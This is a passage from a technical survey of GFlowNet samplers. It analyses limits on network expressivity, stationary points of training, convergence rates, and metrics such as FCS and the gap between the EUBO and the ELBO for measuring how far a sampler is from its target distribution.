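2. In each round, every node gets a new color, determined by its old color and the collection of its neighbors' colors.
3. If the two graphs ever differ in how many nodes have each color, they are not isomorphic. If the number of colors stops growing before that happens, the test is inconclusive.

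Standard graph neural networks cannot distinguish nodes that always have the same color in this test. For example, if a graph has no node features and every node has three neighbors, all nodes keep the same color. The network therefore gives every possible new edge the same probability, even when the edges lead to different graphs with different rewards.

Da Silva and colleagues use this to prove an impossibility result (Theorem 3). Suppose the state graph is a tree, so each state has only one parent, and 1-WL cannot distinguish two possible new edges at some state. If the total reward reachable through one edge differs from the total reachable through the other, no GFlowNet based on such a network can reach a TV of zero.

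In their experiment, the sampler starts from a graph with eight nodes, each with three neighbors, and adds one edge. The two possible results are not isomorphic and have rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. On all four starting graphs they tried, the standard network chose each result half the time, and its TV stayed at 0.4 throughout training.

Unlike a faulty objective, this problem shows up in the loss. With both probabilities stuck at 1/2, training with TB can adjust only $Z_\theta$. The loss is lowest at $Z_\theta = 0.6$, which leaves log-imbalances of 1.10 and −1.10 and a loss of 1.21 on every trajectory. A user might well mistake this plateau for slow training.

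Under Theorem 2, a GFlowNet with a 1-WL network can approximate any distribution over trees if all states are trees and each step adds one edge. The proof uses at least $2n-1$ layers for trees of up to $n$ nodes, so the theorem does not cover shallower networks, which combine information from only part of a large tree.

The impossibility result does not always hold when several routes lead to the same object, because a learned backward policy can sometimes compensate. An example constructed for this report uses the four-trajectory graph with rewards 2, 2 and 1 and a network that must choose $a$ and $b$ with equal probability. Under a uniform backward policy, the balanced flows through $a$ and $b$ are 3 and 2, which this network cannot represent. If only a quarter of $x_2$'s flow comes through $a$, both flows are 2.5 and the network can sample the target exactly. A fixed backward policy can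 therefore create an error that a learned one could avoid.

Da Silva and colleagues propose the look-ahead GFlowNet as a remedy. For each possible action, its policy network receives the vectors of all nodes in the resulting graph, in addition to the vectors of the two nodes that the new edge would join. In the experiment with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, this let the sampler match the target accurately. According to Theorem 4, a look-ahead GFlowNet can represent every distribution that a standard one can, plus some others.

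To gain this extra power, look-ahead must run the network on every possible next state, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the number of those states. It also compares the resulting graphs with the same kind of network, so it cannot distinguish two actions if their resulting graphs are indistinguishable to 1-WL.

One can check for this problem before training by giving the policy network random weights, finding actions with identical probabilities, and testing whether they lead to isomorphic graphs. If they do, equal probabilities are correct, and Kim and colleagues' reward correction depends on them. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the network probably cannot tell the actions apart. Adding node features such as atom types often fixes this.

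### What the gradient does not detect

Training can also stop while the loss is still above zero because the gradient has vanished. Hu and colleagues analyze such stationary points by splitting the log-imbalance in two. Write $\psi_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta h_\theta(\tau)$ for the gradient of the log-imbalance of a trajectory. A small change $u$ in the parameters changes $h_\theta(\tau)$ by about $u^\top\psi_\theta(\tau)$. The tangent part of $h_\theta$ is the combination $u^\top\psi_\theta$ closest to it in mean square under the training distribution $\mu$, and the remainder is

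$$r_\theta=h_\theta-\text{tangent part}.$$

The loss includes a factor of 1/2, so its gradient is $\mathbb E_\mu[h_\theta\psi_\theta]$. As in any least-squares fit, the remainder is orthogonal to every component of $\psi_\theta$, so it contributes nothing to this average. The gradient therefore depends only on the tangent part, which training can reduce.

In the sampler with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, the policy is stuck at 1/2 for each result, so training can only change $\log Z_\theta$, which shifts both log-imbalances by the same amount. At $Z_\theta=1$ they are 1.61 and −0.59. With equal weights, the tangent part is their mean, 0.51, and the remainder is 1.10 for one result and −1.10 for the other. Training lowers $\log Z_\theta$ by 0.51, after which the gradient is zero and the remainder is unchanged.

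### Why a table has no remainder

In a tabular model, every edge flow, or every state flow and step probability, has its own parameter. Hu and colleagues prove that the remainder is then zero on any finite acyclic graph for flow matching (FM), DB and TB. In FM, for example, each state after $s_0$ has an incoming edge whose flow can correct that state's imbalance. Changing that flow also affects the state where the edge starts, so the corrections run from the last states back towards $s_0$.

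The result is less obvious for TB, because there may be many more trajectories than parameters. The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's log-imbalance is $\log Z_\theta$ plus one term per edge. For each state $s$, let $V(s)$ be the average sum of the remaining terms when the sampler continues from $s$. The term for an edge $s\to s'$ then equals $V(s)-V(s')$ plus a deviation, and the deviations at each state average to zero under the forward policy. When these terms are summed along a trajectory, every value except $V(s_0)$ cancels, so the log-imbalance is $\log Z_\theta+V(s_0)$, which is the same for all trajectories, plus the deviations. Changing $\log Z_\theta$ can correct the shared part, and changing the step probabilities can correct the deviations.

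The sampler from earlier sections, which goes to $a$ with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, has log-imbalances of 0.182 through $a$ and −0.223 through $b$. Their average under the sampler is 0.020, which changing $Z_\theta$ can remove. Subtracting this average leaves 0.162 and −0.243. These average to zero with weights 0.6 and 0.4, so changing the first step's probabilities can remove them.

Forward-looking models have the same property if their terminal flows are fixed correctly, because the known energies only shift the log-flows by constants. A neural network is not guaranteed to have this property, because it shares parameters across states.

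### From a small gradient to a small error

Theorem 4.6 of Hu and colleagues combines the split with the coverage ratio $C$ and the mass factor $M$ from the average-loss bound:

$$J(P_T,\pi)\le M\left(\sqrt C\,\epsilon_\mu+\frac{B}{\lambda}\,\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\|\right).$$

Here $\epsilon_\mu$ is the largest root-mean-square remainder over all parameter settings, $B$ is an upper bound on the average size of $\psi_\theta$ where the sampler and target disagree, and $\lambda$ is a lower bound on the nonzero eigenvalues of $\mathbb E_\mu[\psi_\theta\psi_\theta^\top]$. A small $\lambda$ means that some parameter changes barely affect the log-imbalances measured in training, so the problem is badly conditioned.

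For the sampler stuck at 1/2, the gradient term is zero at the stationary point, $M$ is 0.8, $C$ is 1 and $\epsilon_\mu$ is 1.10. The bound is 0.88, which equals the true symmetric KL.

For a tabular model, the first term vanishes. Every stationary point is then a perfect sampler if coverage is finite and $\lambda$ is positive, so the loss has no bad local minima. But the error can still be large when the gradient is small. Suppose one parameter controls how often the earlier sampler, which gives only 0.01% to a region holding 10% of the target, enters that region. With on-policy training and the best $Z_\theta$, the gradient norm is only 0.0007, although the TV is 0.10 and the remainder is zero. This happens because $\lambda$ is about 0.0001, roughly the probability of entering the region. The theorem's bound on the symmetric KL is about 1.7, and the true value is 0.70.

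Two samplers with nearly zero gradients can therefore need opposite remedies. The one stuck at 1/2 needs a different network, and the one that neglects a region needs training trajectories from that region. Hu and colleagues also give an inequality that helps to separate the cases:

$$2\mathcal L\le\|r_\theta\|_\mu^2+\frac{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal L\|^2}{\lambda},$$

where $\|r_\theta\|_\mu^2$ is the mean square of the remainder. If the loss stays well above zero while the second term is tiny, the rest must come from the remainder.

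Measuring the remainder directly is hard for a large network. One could regress the log-imbalances of sampled trajectories on their gradients, but a network usually has far more parameters than the sample has trajectories. The regression can then fit almost anything, so the remainder looks like zero even if it is large on the rest of the graph. A more practical test is to train a larger network, or one with look-ahead, on the same training distribution. If the plateau drops, the first network probably contributed to it.

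### How fast the loss falls, and under what conditions

Hu and colleagues also prove how quickly stochastic gradient descent approaches the limit set by the remainder. In the table, $T$ is the number of training steps, and $\bar\epsilon$ bounds the root-mean-square remainder throughout training. The table omits constant factors. The step size shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

| Training setup | Expected loss after $T$ steps | Extra condition |
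|---|---|---|
| Fixed training distribution | $\bar\epsilon^2+1/T$ | none |
| Training distribution changes with the policy | $\bar\epsilon^2+1/T$ | sampling drifts slowly |
| Separate updates of $P_B$, shrinking as $t^{-3/2}$ | $\bar\epsilon^2+1/T$ | sampling is fixed or drifts slowly |
| Separate updates of $P_B$, shrinking as $t^{-b}$ with $1<b<3/2$ | $\bar\epsilon^2+T^{-2(b-1)}$ | sampling is fixed or drifts slowly |

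In the first two rows, the backward policy is either fixed or trained with the same balance loss as the forward policy. All four rows assume a smooth loss, unbiased gradient estimates with limited noise, and a $\lambda$ that stays above a fixed positive value throughout training.

If the coverage ratio also stays bounded, the average-loss theorem implies that the expected symmetric KL falls as $\bar\epsilon+1/\sqrt T$ in the first three rows. For TB, the sharper inequality $J\le2C\mathcal L$ from the earlier section improves this to $\bar\epsilon^2+1/T$ (the author's own calculation). In both cases, the $\bar\epsilon$ term remains however many training steps are taken.

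The condition on sampling matters because most GFlowNets train partly on their own samples. Each update then also changes the weights in the average loss, which can undo some of the progress. Hu and colleagues require

$$\rho=\frac{C_\omega K_\theta}{\sqrt\lambda}<1,$$

where $C_\omega$ measures how strongly the loss reacts to a change in the training distribution and $K_\theta$ how far that distribution moves with each update. Mixing in a fixed exploration distribution with probability 5% multiplies $C_\omega$ by $\sqrt{0.95}$, a reduction of less than 3%. Drawing half of the trajectories from a frozen replay buffer multiplies it by 0.71. It is more effective to let the sampler that generates training data follow the trained one slowly. If it makes only a tenth of each parameter change, $K_\theta$ falls to a tenth of its value under direct copying.

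A separately trained backward policy needs its own limit, because each of its updates changes the balance equations that the forward policy is trained to satisfy. With $b=1.25$, for instance, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks only as $1/\sqrt T$. Updates of constant size satisfy none of these conditions.

Hu and colleagues have not verified the conditions on coverage, conditioning and drift for neural networks, which is a serious gap. For the sampler that neglects a tenth of its target, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, so $C_\omega K_\theta$ would have to stay below 0.01. If the probability of entering the neglected region fell towards zero, $\lambda$ would too. The theorems therefore give no assurance about samplers that are losing a mode, which is when users would need it most.

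### Rates for a different loss

An earlier convergence analysis, *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025), applies less widely than it seems to, because it uses different losses from the squared log-ratios that practitioners use. Its FM loss is the square of the plain difference between inflow and outflow, and its DB and TB losses are the square of a ratio minus 1.

The choice of loss matters most for missing modes. If a forward flow is a thousand times too small, the ratio is 0.001 and Yu's DB loss is almost exactly 1. If it is a thousand times too large, the loss is about a million. The squared logarithm of the ratio is about 48 in both cases. We can therefore infer little about how quickly training reduces one of these losses from a result about the other.

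The TB loss in Yu's paper also lacks the backward probabilities, an omission that Hu and colleagues regard as a typo. If the loss were used as printed, with a learned $Z$, it would reach zero at the naive sampler, which counts an object's reward once for every route to it. More training would not correct this error.

For a fixed backward policy, Yu proves that the smallest expected squared gradient norm over $T$ steps shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ for flow matching (FM) and $T^{-1/3}$ for detailed balance (DB). The rate for DB is slower because dividing by small backward probabilities can make its gradients noisy. Both rates apply only to the gradient at the best step of the run, which may not be the last, and the sampling error can be large even when the gradient is small.

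Yu also estimates how many trajectories training needs to reach a TV of $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For $|S|$ states and trajectories of length at most $L$, the number grows as

$$\frac{|S|\,L\,\log(|S|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With the $10^{16}$ states of the original molecule task and $\epsilon=0.05$, this exceeds $10^{18}$ even before counting the length, the logarithm and the unknown constant. The result also assumes that at every stage of training each state appears in a sampled trajectory with probability at least $c/|S|$, for some fixed $c$. A sampler that has collapsed into one region can violate this assumption badly, although Yu calls the assumptions mild.

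## Measuring the distance from the target with samples

Even a sampler with a correct objective and an adequate network can be inaccurate, so the next step is to measure its error directly by comparing how often it produces an object with how often it should. The reward gives the target probability up to the unknown factor $1/Z$. The learned probability $P_T(x)$ is harder to compute because it is a sum over every trajectory that ends in $x$.

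### The probability of one object

In some tasks this sum is short. Tiapkin, Agarkov and colleagues (2025), in *gfnx*, describe a software library of standard GFlowNet test problems, one of which is to write DNA sequences of length 8 from left to right. Only one trajectory leads to each sequence, so $P_T(x)$ is the product of eight step probabilities, and with only 65,536 sequences a user can calculate the total variation distance (TV) exactly. In another problem, the sampler builds small molecules from five blocks and may attach each new block at either end. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, point out that a string of length $k$ then has $2^{k-1}$ trajectories, so the sum for five blocks has only 16 terms.

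If there are many trajectories but few states, one can work forward from $s_0$ and compute the probability of visiting each state from those of its parents. For example, the sampler in the set task from earlier sections can build a set of 16 elements in about 21 trillion orders, but every state on the way is one of that set's 65,536 subsets.

When neither method is feasible, one can use the estimate mentioned in the previous section, which averages over walks back from $x$:

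$$P_T(x)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right].$$

The formula holds because multiplying each ratio by $P_B(\tau\mid x)$ gives $P_F(\tau)$, and summing this over all routes to $x$ gives $P_T(x)$. $P_B$ must be able to take every route that the sampler can. For unlabelled graphs, the formula also needs the symmetry correction from the previous section.

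The slightly wrong sampler on the four-trajectory graph reaches $x_2$ through $a$ with probability 0.3 and through $b$ with probability 0.2. With a uniform backward policy, the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.4, and their average is the correct value, 0.5.

How much the ratios vary depends on the log-imbalance. From its definition,

$$\frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau\mid x)}=\frac{R(x)}{Z_\theta}\,e^{h(\tau)}.$$

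A single trajectory therefore gives the exact answer if all trajectories into $x$ have the same log-imbalance, even if it isn't zero. Otherwise, the number of trajectories needed rises steeply as the log-imbalances vary more. If $h$ is roughly normal among the backward walks from $x$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, the relative variance of one ratio is $e^{\sigma^2}-1$. An estimate with a 10% standard error then needs about 4 trajectories for $\sigma=0.2$, 170 for $\sigma=1$ and 810,000 for $\sigma=3$. With too few trajectories, the estimate is usually too low, because much of the average comes from rare, very large ratios.

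A nearly deterministic backward policy can cause the same problem. In *On the Generation Order in GFlowNets*, Gritsaev, Katasonov and colleagues (2026) train such policies by penalizing their entropy, so that the sampler settles on a consistent building order. Suppose the backward policy at $x_2$ chooses $a$ with probability 0.99. The ratios are then 0.303 through $a$ and 20 through $b$. They still average 0.5, but about nine in ten batches of ten backward walks never pass through $b$, and the estimate from those batches is 0.303. Drawing the walks from a more even distribution avoids this, and the formula remains correct as long as that distribution's probabilities are in the denominator.

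### Why counting samples is not enough

A simple way to estimate the distance is to draw many objects, count how often each one appears and compare the frequencies with the target. This empirical $L_1$ error, which is twice the empirical TV, works well if there are many samples per object. It becomes useless when objects vastly outnumber samples, because most objects then have a frequency of zero however accurate the sampler is.

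With 10,000 samples from a million objects with equal rewards, a perfect sampler has an empirical TV of 0.9900, since 99% of the objects do not appear. A sampler that never produces half of the objects and is uniform over the rest has a true TV of 0.5, but its empirical TV is 0.9901, too close to the perfect sampler's to tell the two apart. When rewards are equal, reducing the noise in the empirical TV to 0.01 takes about 1,600 samples per object, or 1.6 billion in this case.

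Tiapkin and colleagues' test problems include peptides of up to 60 amino acids, and there are about $10^{78}$ such peptides. Researchers have mostly relied on indirect scores for problems of this size.

### What the usual scores measure

Many papers count the high-reward objects, or modes, that a method finds during training, or average the rewards of the best 100. Both scores are useful for judging a search for good candidates, but they don't measure accuracy, because a sampler can raise both by producing high-reward objects too often.

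For example, suppose 1,000 modes with equal rewards hold 10% of the target probability. In 10,000 draws, a perfect sampler hits modes about 1,000 times and finds about 632 distinct ones. A sampler that produces only modes finds nearly all 1,000, although its TV distance from the target is 0.9. Counts from training can also include objects that the final sampler no longer produces, as the RNA results for Adaptive Teacher suggest.

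Shen and colleagues proposed a check on the rewards of the samples. They had noticed that GFlowNets tend to produce too many low-reward objects. In the founding paper's molecule task, the logarithm of the learned probability rose by only 0.58 for each unit of log-reward, instead of by 1. A molecule with ten times the reward of another was therefore only 3.8 times as likely. In their own experiments, the mean reward of the samples started well below the target's and in some cases never reached it. Later papers turned this comparison into an accuracy score for $N$ samples:

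$$\text{accuracy}=\min\left\{\frac{\frac1N\sum_{i}R(x_i)}{\sum_x\pi(x)R(x)},\ 1\right\}.$$

The denominator is the mean reward under the target, which Shen and colleagues could calculate because they chose tasks with enumerable objects.

Because accuracy is capped at 1, every sampler whose mean reward is too high scores 100%. In the four-trajectory graph, the target's mean reward is 1.5, so a sampler that always returns $x_2$, with a mean of 2, gets a perfect score. Removing the cap would not be enough, because a sampler that returns $x_1$ half the time and $x_2$ the other half has the correct mean but never returns $x_3$. It also has the correct distribution of rewards, so it would pass the Anderson–Darling test, which Shen and colleagues used to compare whole reward distributions. They acknowledge that their evaluation covers only rewards.

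Da Silva and colleagues tested the accuracy score on a correct trajectory-balance (TB) sampler and on the faulty samplers from the previous section, which were the forward-looking and learned-energy GFlowNets with free terminal flows. The tasks were to generate sets, bags of eight elements (in which elements may repeat), and DNA sequences whose reward is their measured binding to a yeast protein.

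| Task | Learned-energy, free flows | Forward-looking, free flows | TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100% | 100% | 93.7 ± 1.0% |
| Bags | 100% | 100% | 81.4 ± 6.9% |
| DNA sequences | 100% | not tested | 97.0 ± 0.8% |

The two faulty samplers always scored 100%, while the correct one scored between 81% and 97%. The faulty samplers also did better on the average reward of their best 100 objects, as they had on the number of modes, so a researcher who used these three scores would always have chosen a faulty sampler.

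Another common score is the rank correlation between learned probability and reward on a set of test objects. It uses $P_T(x)$ and so comes closer to measuring the distance from the target, but as Shen and colleagues point out, it can be 1 even when the sampler is wrong. For example, the naive sampler from the first section has a perfect rank correlation because its probabilities are proportional to the squares of the rewards.

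Plotting $\log P_T(x)$ against $\log R(x)$ reveals more, because a correct sampler's points lie on a line with slope 1. Here the slope is 2. But even if the points fit a line of slope 1 perfectly, the plot covers only the test objects. If the sampler neglects a region that contains no test objects, only the height of the line changes, and checking the height requires knowing $Z$.

### Comparing small sets of objects

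Flow Consistency in Subgraphs (FCS), which da Silva and colleagues introduced, avoids $Z$ by comparing probabilities within small sets of objects. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a batch of trajectories from some fixed policy and let $S$ be the set of objects in which they end.
2. Compute or estimate $P_T(x)$ for each object in $S$.
3. Divide these probabilities by their sum, and divide the rewards in $S$ by theirs. This gives two distributions over $S$.
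4. Compute the TV between the two.
5. Repeat with new sets and average the results.

In their experiment on sets, they used 32 batches of up to 128 objects, so they needed $P_T(x)$ for at most 4,096 objects.

For the slightly wrong sampler, whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, there are three possible pairs:

| Pair | Learned share of first object | Target share of first object | TV within the pair |
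|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,x_2$ | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.042 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| $x_2,x_3$ | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.048 |

If all pairs are equally likely, FCS is 0.063, which is close to the true TV of 0.05 but not equal to it.

In Theorem 5, da Silva and colleagues state that FCS is zero exactly when TV is zero, provided that every set of a fixed size of at least 2 has a positive chance of selection. If TV is zero, it follows immediately that FCS is zero. Conversely, suppose FCS is zero. Any two objects occur together in some set, so the ratio of their learned probabilities equals the ratio of their rewards. $P_T$ is therefore proportional to $R$ over all objects, so it equals the target.

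In experiments, the rank correlation between FCS and TV was 0.99 on sets and 0.90 on sequences, and FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute. FCS also correctly ranked the TB sampler as the most accurate in the test with free terminal flows.

These are good results, but the tasks were favorable. In both, $P_T(x)$ can be calculated exactly, whereas noisy estimates would raise FCS. For example, an independent 10% error in each probability adds about 0.04 to the score of an otherwise correct sampler. The rewards in the set task are also fairly even, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 in the log-reward by the author's estimate, so no small group of objects dominates the target.

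### How much FCS proves

Corollary 1 of da Silva and colleagues is meant to show how close FCS is to TV. Write $n$ for the number of objects, $\beta$ for the size of the sets, and $P_T(S)$ and $\pi(S)$ for the total probabilities of a set. If the chance of drawing a set is proportional to $P_T(S)$, then

$$\left|TV(P_T,\pi)-FCS\right|\ \le\ \frac{n}{2\beta}\,\max_S\left|P_T(S)-\pi(S)\right|.$$

With a million objects and sets of 128, the factor in front is about 3,900, so the bound is vacuous unless the learned and target probabilities of every possible set agree to within 0.00026. If all rewards are equal, each set has a target probability of 0.000128. The bound then becomes vacuous as soon as the sampler produces 128 of the objects three times as often as it should, even though these objects add only 0.00026 to the TV.

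The problem extends beyond one choice of numbers. By the author's own calculation, the right-hand side is never smaller than the TV when there are at least three times as many objects as a set contains ($n\ge3\beta$). The sampler's total excess on over-produced objects equals its total shortfall on all others, and both equal the TV. One of these two groups contains at most half of all objects. If that group has at least $\beta$ members, its $\beta$ largest errors add up to at least $2\beta/n$ times the TV. If it has fewer, a set can contain the whole group plus the objects with the smallest errors from the other group. That set's error is at least $(1-\beta/n)$ times the TV, which is at least $2\beta/n$ times the TV when $n\ge3\beta$. Multiplying by $n/2\beta$ gives at least the TV in either case. The corollary would therefore still hold as an upper limit on TV if it left out FCS.

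The second-to-last step of the published proof gives a more useful bound, which uses the average of $|P_T(S)-\pi(S)|$ over all possible sets instead of the maximum. For example, if a million objects have equal rewards, and the sampler produces a random half of them 20% too often and the rest 20% too rarely, the TV is 0.10. The bound on the difference between FCS and TV is also 0.10 with the maximum, but 0.007 with the average.

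This helps only if the errors are spread over many objects. If the sampler never produces one object that has 10% of the target probability, the bound with the average is again 0.10. Hardly any set contains that object, so FCS is about 0.0001 even though the TV is 0.10.

The policy that supplies the sets matters for the same reason. The sampler described earlier gives only 0.01% of its probability to a region holding 10% of the target and is otherwise balanced. If the 4,096 objects come from this sampler, there is about a two-in-three chance that none lies in the region, and FCS is then zero. Drawing objects uniformly solves this if the region contains a tenth of all objects. But if the region consists of 100 very good objects among a million, the chance of missing it is again about two in three.

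It is therefore better to add objects from other sources, such as a replay buffer, a separate search or a list of known good candidates. Lei and colleagues also compare the two distributions on a subset of objects, but they keep the subset fixed. Their conclusion extends to the whole space only if the subset holds nearly all of the reward and $Z_\theta$ matches its total. Neither method can detect a region if nobody has an object from it.

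### Why the missing information is in Z

If $Z$ were known, the sampler's own output would be enough to measure TV:

$$TV(P_T,\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim P_T}\left[\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\pi(x)}{P_T(x)}\right)\right].$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 samples with exact values of $P_T(x)$ would usually estimate the distance to within 0.01. The sampler that misses a tenth of the target's probability makes everything else about 11% too likely, and the formula gives the correct distance of 0.10.

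There is also an exact way to obtain $Z$ from the sampler. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) proves that

$$\log Z=\log Z_\theta+\log\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_F}\left[e^{-h(\tau)}\right].$$

For the slightly wrong sampler, $e^{-h}$ is 0.833 on the trajectories through $a$ and 1.25 on those through $b$. The average with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is exactly 1, which confirms that $Z_\theta=4$ is correct.

The identity also holds for the sampler that neglects a region, but a tenth of the average comes from one trajectory in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 trajectories usually contains none of these and gives an estimate of $0.9Z$. The TV formula returns zero when this estimate replaces $Z$.

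### The gap between two estimates of log Z

Samples from the target would settle the matter. Define the log-weight of a trajectory as

$$\log w(\tau)=\log\frac{R(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)}{P_F(\tau)}=\log Z_\theta-h(\tau).$$

Its average over the sampler's own trajectories is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. For the evidence upper bound, or EUBO, one draws objects from the target, walks back from them according to $P_B$, and averages the log-weights of these trajectories. With $Q$ again the distribution of such trajectories,

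$$\text{ELBO}=\log Z-KL(P_F\,\|\,Q),\qquad \text{EUBO}=\log Z+KL(Q\,\|\,P_F).$$

The true $\log Z$ lies between the two. Subtracting them removes it:

$$\text{EUBO}-\text{ELBO}=J(P_F,Q).$$

The gap between the EUBO and the ELBO equals the symmetric KL between trajectory distributions, which the average-loss theorem only bounds. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most half the square root of the gap. For the slightly wrong sampler, the ELBO is 1.366, $\log Z$ is 1.386 and the EUBO is 1.407, so the gap is 0.041 and TV is at most 0.10.

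A missing region widens the EUBO's half of the gap much more than the ELBO's. For the sampler that neglects a tenth of the target, the EUBO is 0.60 above $\log Z$, while the ELBO is only 0.10 below it, a shortfall no one would notice without knowing $\log Z$. If a sampler gives part of the target no probability, the EUBO is infinite, but the ELBO can still be close to $\log Z$.

*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for samplers of continuous distributions and uses the EUBO to measure mode collapse. It also compares two versions of the effective sample size, which indicates how evenly the weights $w$ are distributed, one using samples from the model and the other using samples from the target. As long as the sampler can reach every object, both versions have the same true value, which is about 0.01 for the sampler that neglects a region. But with 1,000 of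 the sampler's own trajectories, the estimate is usually 1, the best possible score, because all the weights in the sample are equal. With 1,000 samples from the target, about 100 lie in the neglected region and the estimate is close to 0.01.

*On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) also warns that a high ELBO can be misleading and recommends using the gap between the EUBO and the ELBO to judge quality. Gritsaev and colleagues report both bounds for GFlowNets. In one of their tasks, the sampler fills in numbers on the nodes of a graph, where most numbers equal the sum of their parents' numbers, up to occasional errors. The same rules can be used to draw exact samples from the target, and the rewards add up to 1, so $\log Z=0$. On 500 new graphs, a sampler with a random fixed order had an ELBO of −2.50 and an EUBO of 2.44, a gap of 4.94. Their method, which learns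 the order, had −0.10 and 0.11, a gap of 0.21. The smaller gap limits the average TV to 0.23, while the larger one gives a bound above 1, which is vacuous because TV can't exceed 1.

Other recent work reports only the lower bound, the ELBO. *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) computes it from objects the sampler generates and uses it to measure fit to the target. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train samplers to maximize the ELBO itself, which equals $\log Z-KL(P_F\,\|\,Q)$. A rising ELBO then shows that the optimizer is working, but the sampler may still be missing a region of the target.

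The gap is hard to use mainly because it requires samples from the target, which are available for only 5 of the 12 targets in the benchmark of Blessing and colleagues. Reweighting the sampler's own trajectories by $w$ is not a substitute for target samples. In the example with the neglected region, all weights in a typical sample are equal, so the reweighted EUBO equals the ELBO and the estimated gap is zero. It is safer to test the same architecture and training method on a related problem with a known target. A long MCMC run can also supply samples if it has reached all the important regions.

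The gap can also be large when the sampler matches the target, because it compares trajectories as well as finished objects. For example, the first section's balanced sampler that sends three quarters of $x_2$'s flow through $a$ has a TV of zero, but its gap is 0.14 if the evaluation uses a uniform backward policy. Replacing the trajectory ratio with an estimate of $P_T(x)$ for the objects in both samples removes this error.

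| Measure | What it needs | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact TV | $P_T(x)$ and $R(x)$ for every object | None |
| Empirical $L_1$ error | Many samples per object and the target probabilities | Almost any fault when objects outnumber samples |
| Modes found, average top reward | A reward threshold or a ranking | Too many high-reward objects, wrong proportions, modes lost after training |
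| Reward-based accuracy | The target's mean reward | Mean reward too high, errors that leave the mean unchanged |
| Correlation of log-probability and log-reward | $P_T(x)$ for test objects | Wrong slope, regions without test objects |
| FCS | $P_T(x)$ for many small sets of objects | Regions that the sets rarely include, errors on a few dominant objects |
| ELBO alone | Trajectories from the sampler | Missing regions, unless $\log Z$ is known |
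| Gap between EUBO and ELBO | Trajectories from the sampler and samples from the target | Regions absent from the target samples |

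## Testing a sampler on states it never visited

A GFlowNet that trains on a million molecules out of $10^{16}$ also assigns a probability to every molecule it has not seen. The accuracy of that probability depends on what is new about the molecule. It may combine familiar parts in a new way, be longer than anything in training, or contain a part that training never used. In early tests, networks handled new combinations fairly well, but greater length only to a limited extent. If a part never appears in training, the data contain no information about its effect on the reward, so the sampler's probabilities for molecules with that part are unreliable.

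### A missing element

da Silva, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets*, constructed an example with a missing part. (The FCS measure comes from another paper by an overlapping team.) The sampler builds sets of six elements out of 32. Each element has a utility, and the reward of a set is the exponential of the sum of its elements' utilities. During training, the policy that generates the trajectories never picks element 1, but it can produce every set without it. These sets make up $(32-6)/32$, or 81%, of all sets. With 64 elements the share rises to 91%, and larger collections bring it as close to 100% as one likes.

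In both cases the sampler failed to learn the target. The same network succeeded with ordinary $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, which sometimes picks element 1.

The percentages count every set that training could reach, whether or not it did. Each run lasted 1,500 epochs with a batch size of 128, or about 192,000 trajectories. These can cover at most 21% of the 906,192 sets of six out of 32 elements, and at most 0.3% of the roughly 75 million sets of six out of 64. With 64 elements, the successful sampler therefore learned from at most 0.3% of all sets, while the one that failed could reach 91%.

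Just 64 utilities determine all 75 million rewards, so the share of states visited is the wrong measure here. If training picks the elements about equally often, each appears in about 18,000 of the sampled sets, which is plenty to learn its utility. If training leaves out element 1, that element's utility is missing, which affects every set that contains it.

### What zero loss leaves open

Like the earlier sampler that trained only on the trajectories through $a$, this one can have zero training loss and still be wrong. A short calculation by the author shows what the loss leaves open. Let $q$ be the probability that the trained sampler includes element 1, and let $Z'$ be the total reward of all sets without it. Suppose the trajectory-balance (TB) loss is zero on every trajectory that avoids element 1. Adding up the balance equations over these trajectories gives

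$$Z_\theta\,(1-q)=Z'.$$

Any $q$ below 1 satisfies this equation if $Z_\theta$ changes with it. The loss fixes the proportions among the sets without element 1 but does not determine the total probability of all other sets. More generally, a sampler has zero training loss if it is balanced for a reward function that agrees with the true one on the training objects. Which of these functions the sampler fits depends on the network and the optimizer.

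No choice of network avoids the problem. Suppose all 906,192 sets have equal rewards, so sets with element 1 hold 19% of the target probability. In a second problem, sets with element 1 have ten times the reward of the others and hold 70%. Training without element 1 is identical in both problems and produces the same sampler, but the total variation distance (TV) between the two targets is 0.51. By the triangle inequality, the sampler's TV from the target is at least 0.255 in at least one of the problems.

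### The chi-square factor

da Silva and colleagues express the dependence on training data in their Proposition 4.2. Let $\mu_T$ be the distribution of finished objects in training and $U$ the uniform distribution over all objects. The chi-square divergence

$$\chi^2(U\,\|\,\mu_T)=\sum_x\frac{U(x)^2}{\mu_T(x)}-1$$

is zero if training draws all objects equally often, and infinite if it never draws some of them. The proposition states that

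$$TV(P_T,\pi)\lesssim\sqrt{\left(1+\chi^2(U\,\|\,\mu_T)\right)\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\mu_T}\,\mathbb E_{\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\log\frac{P_F(\tau)}{\pi(x)P_B(\tau\mid x)}\right)^2\right]}.$$

The expectation is the mean TB loss with $Z_\theta$ set to the true $Z$. The chi-square factor comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which replaces an average over all objects with one over the training distribution.

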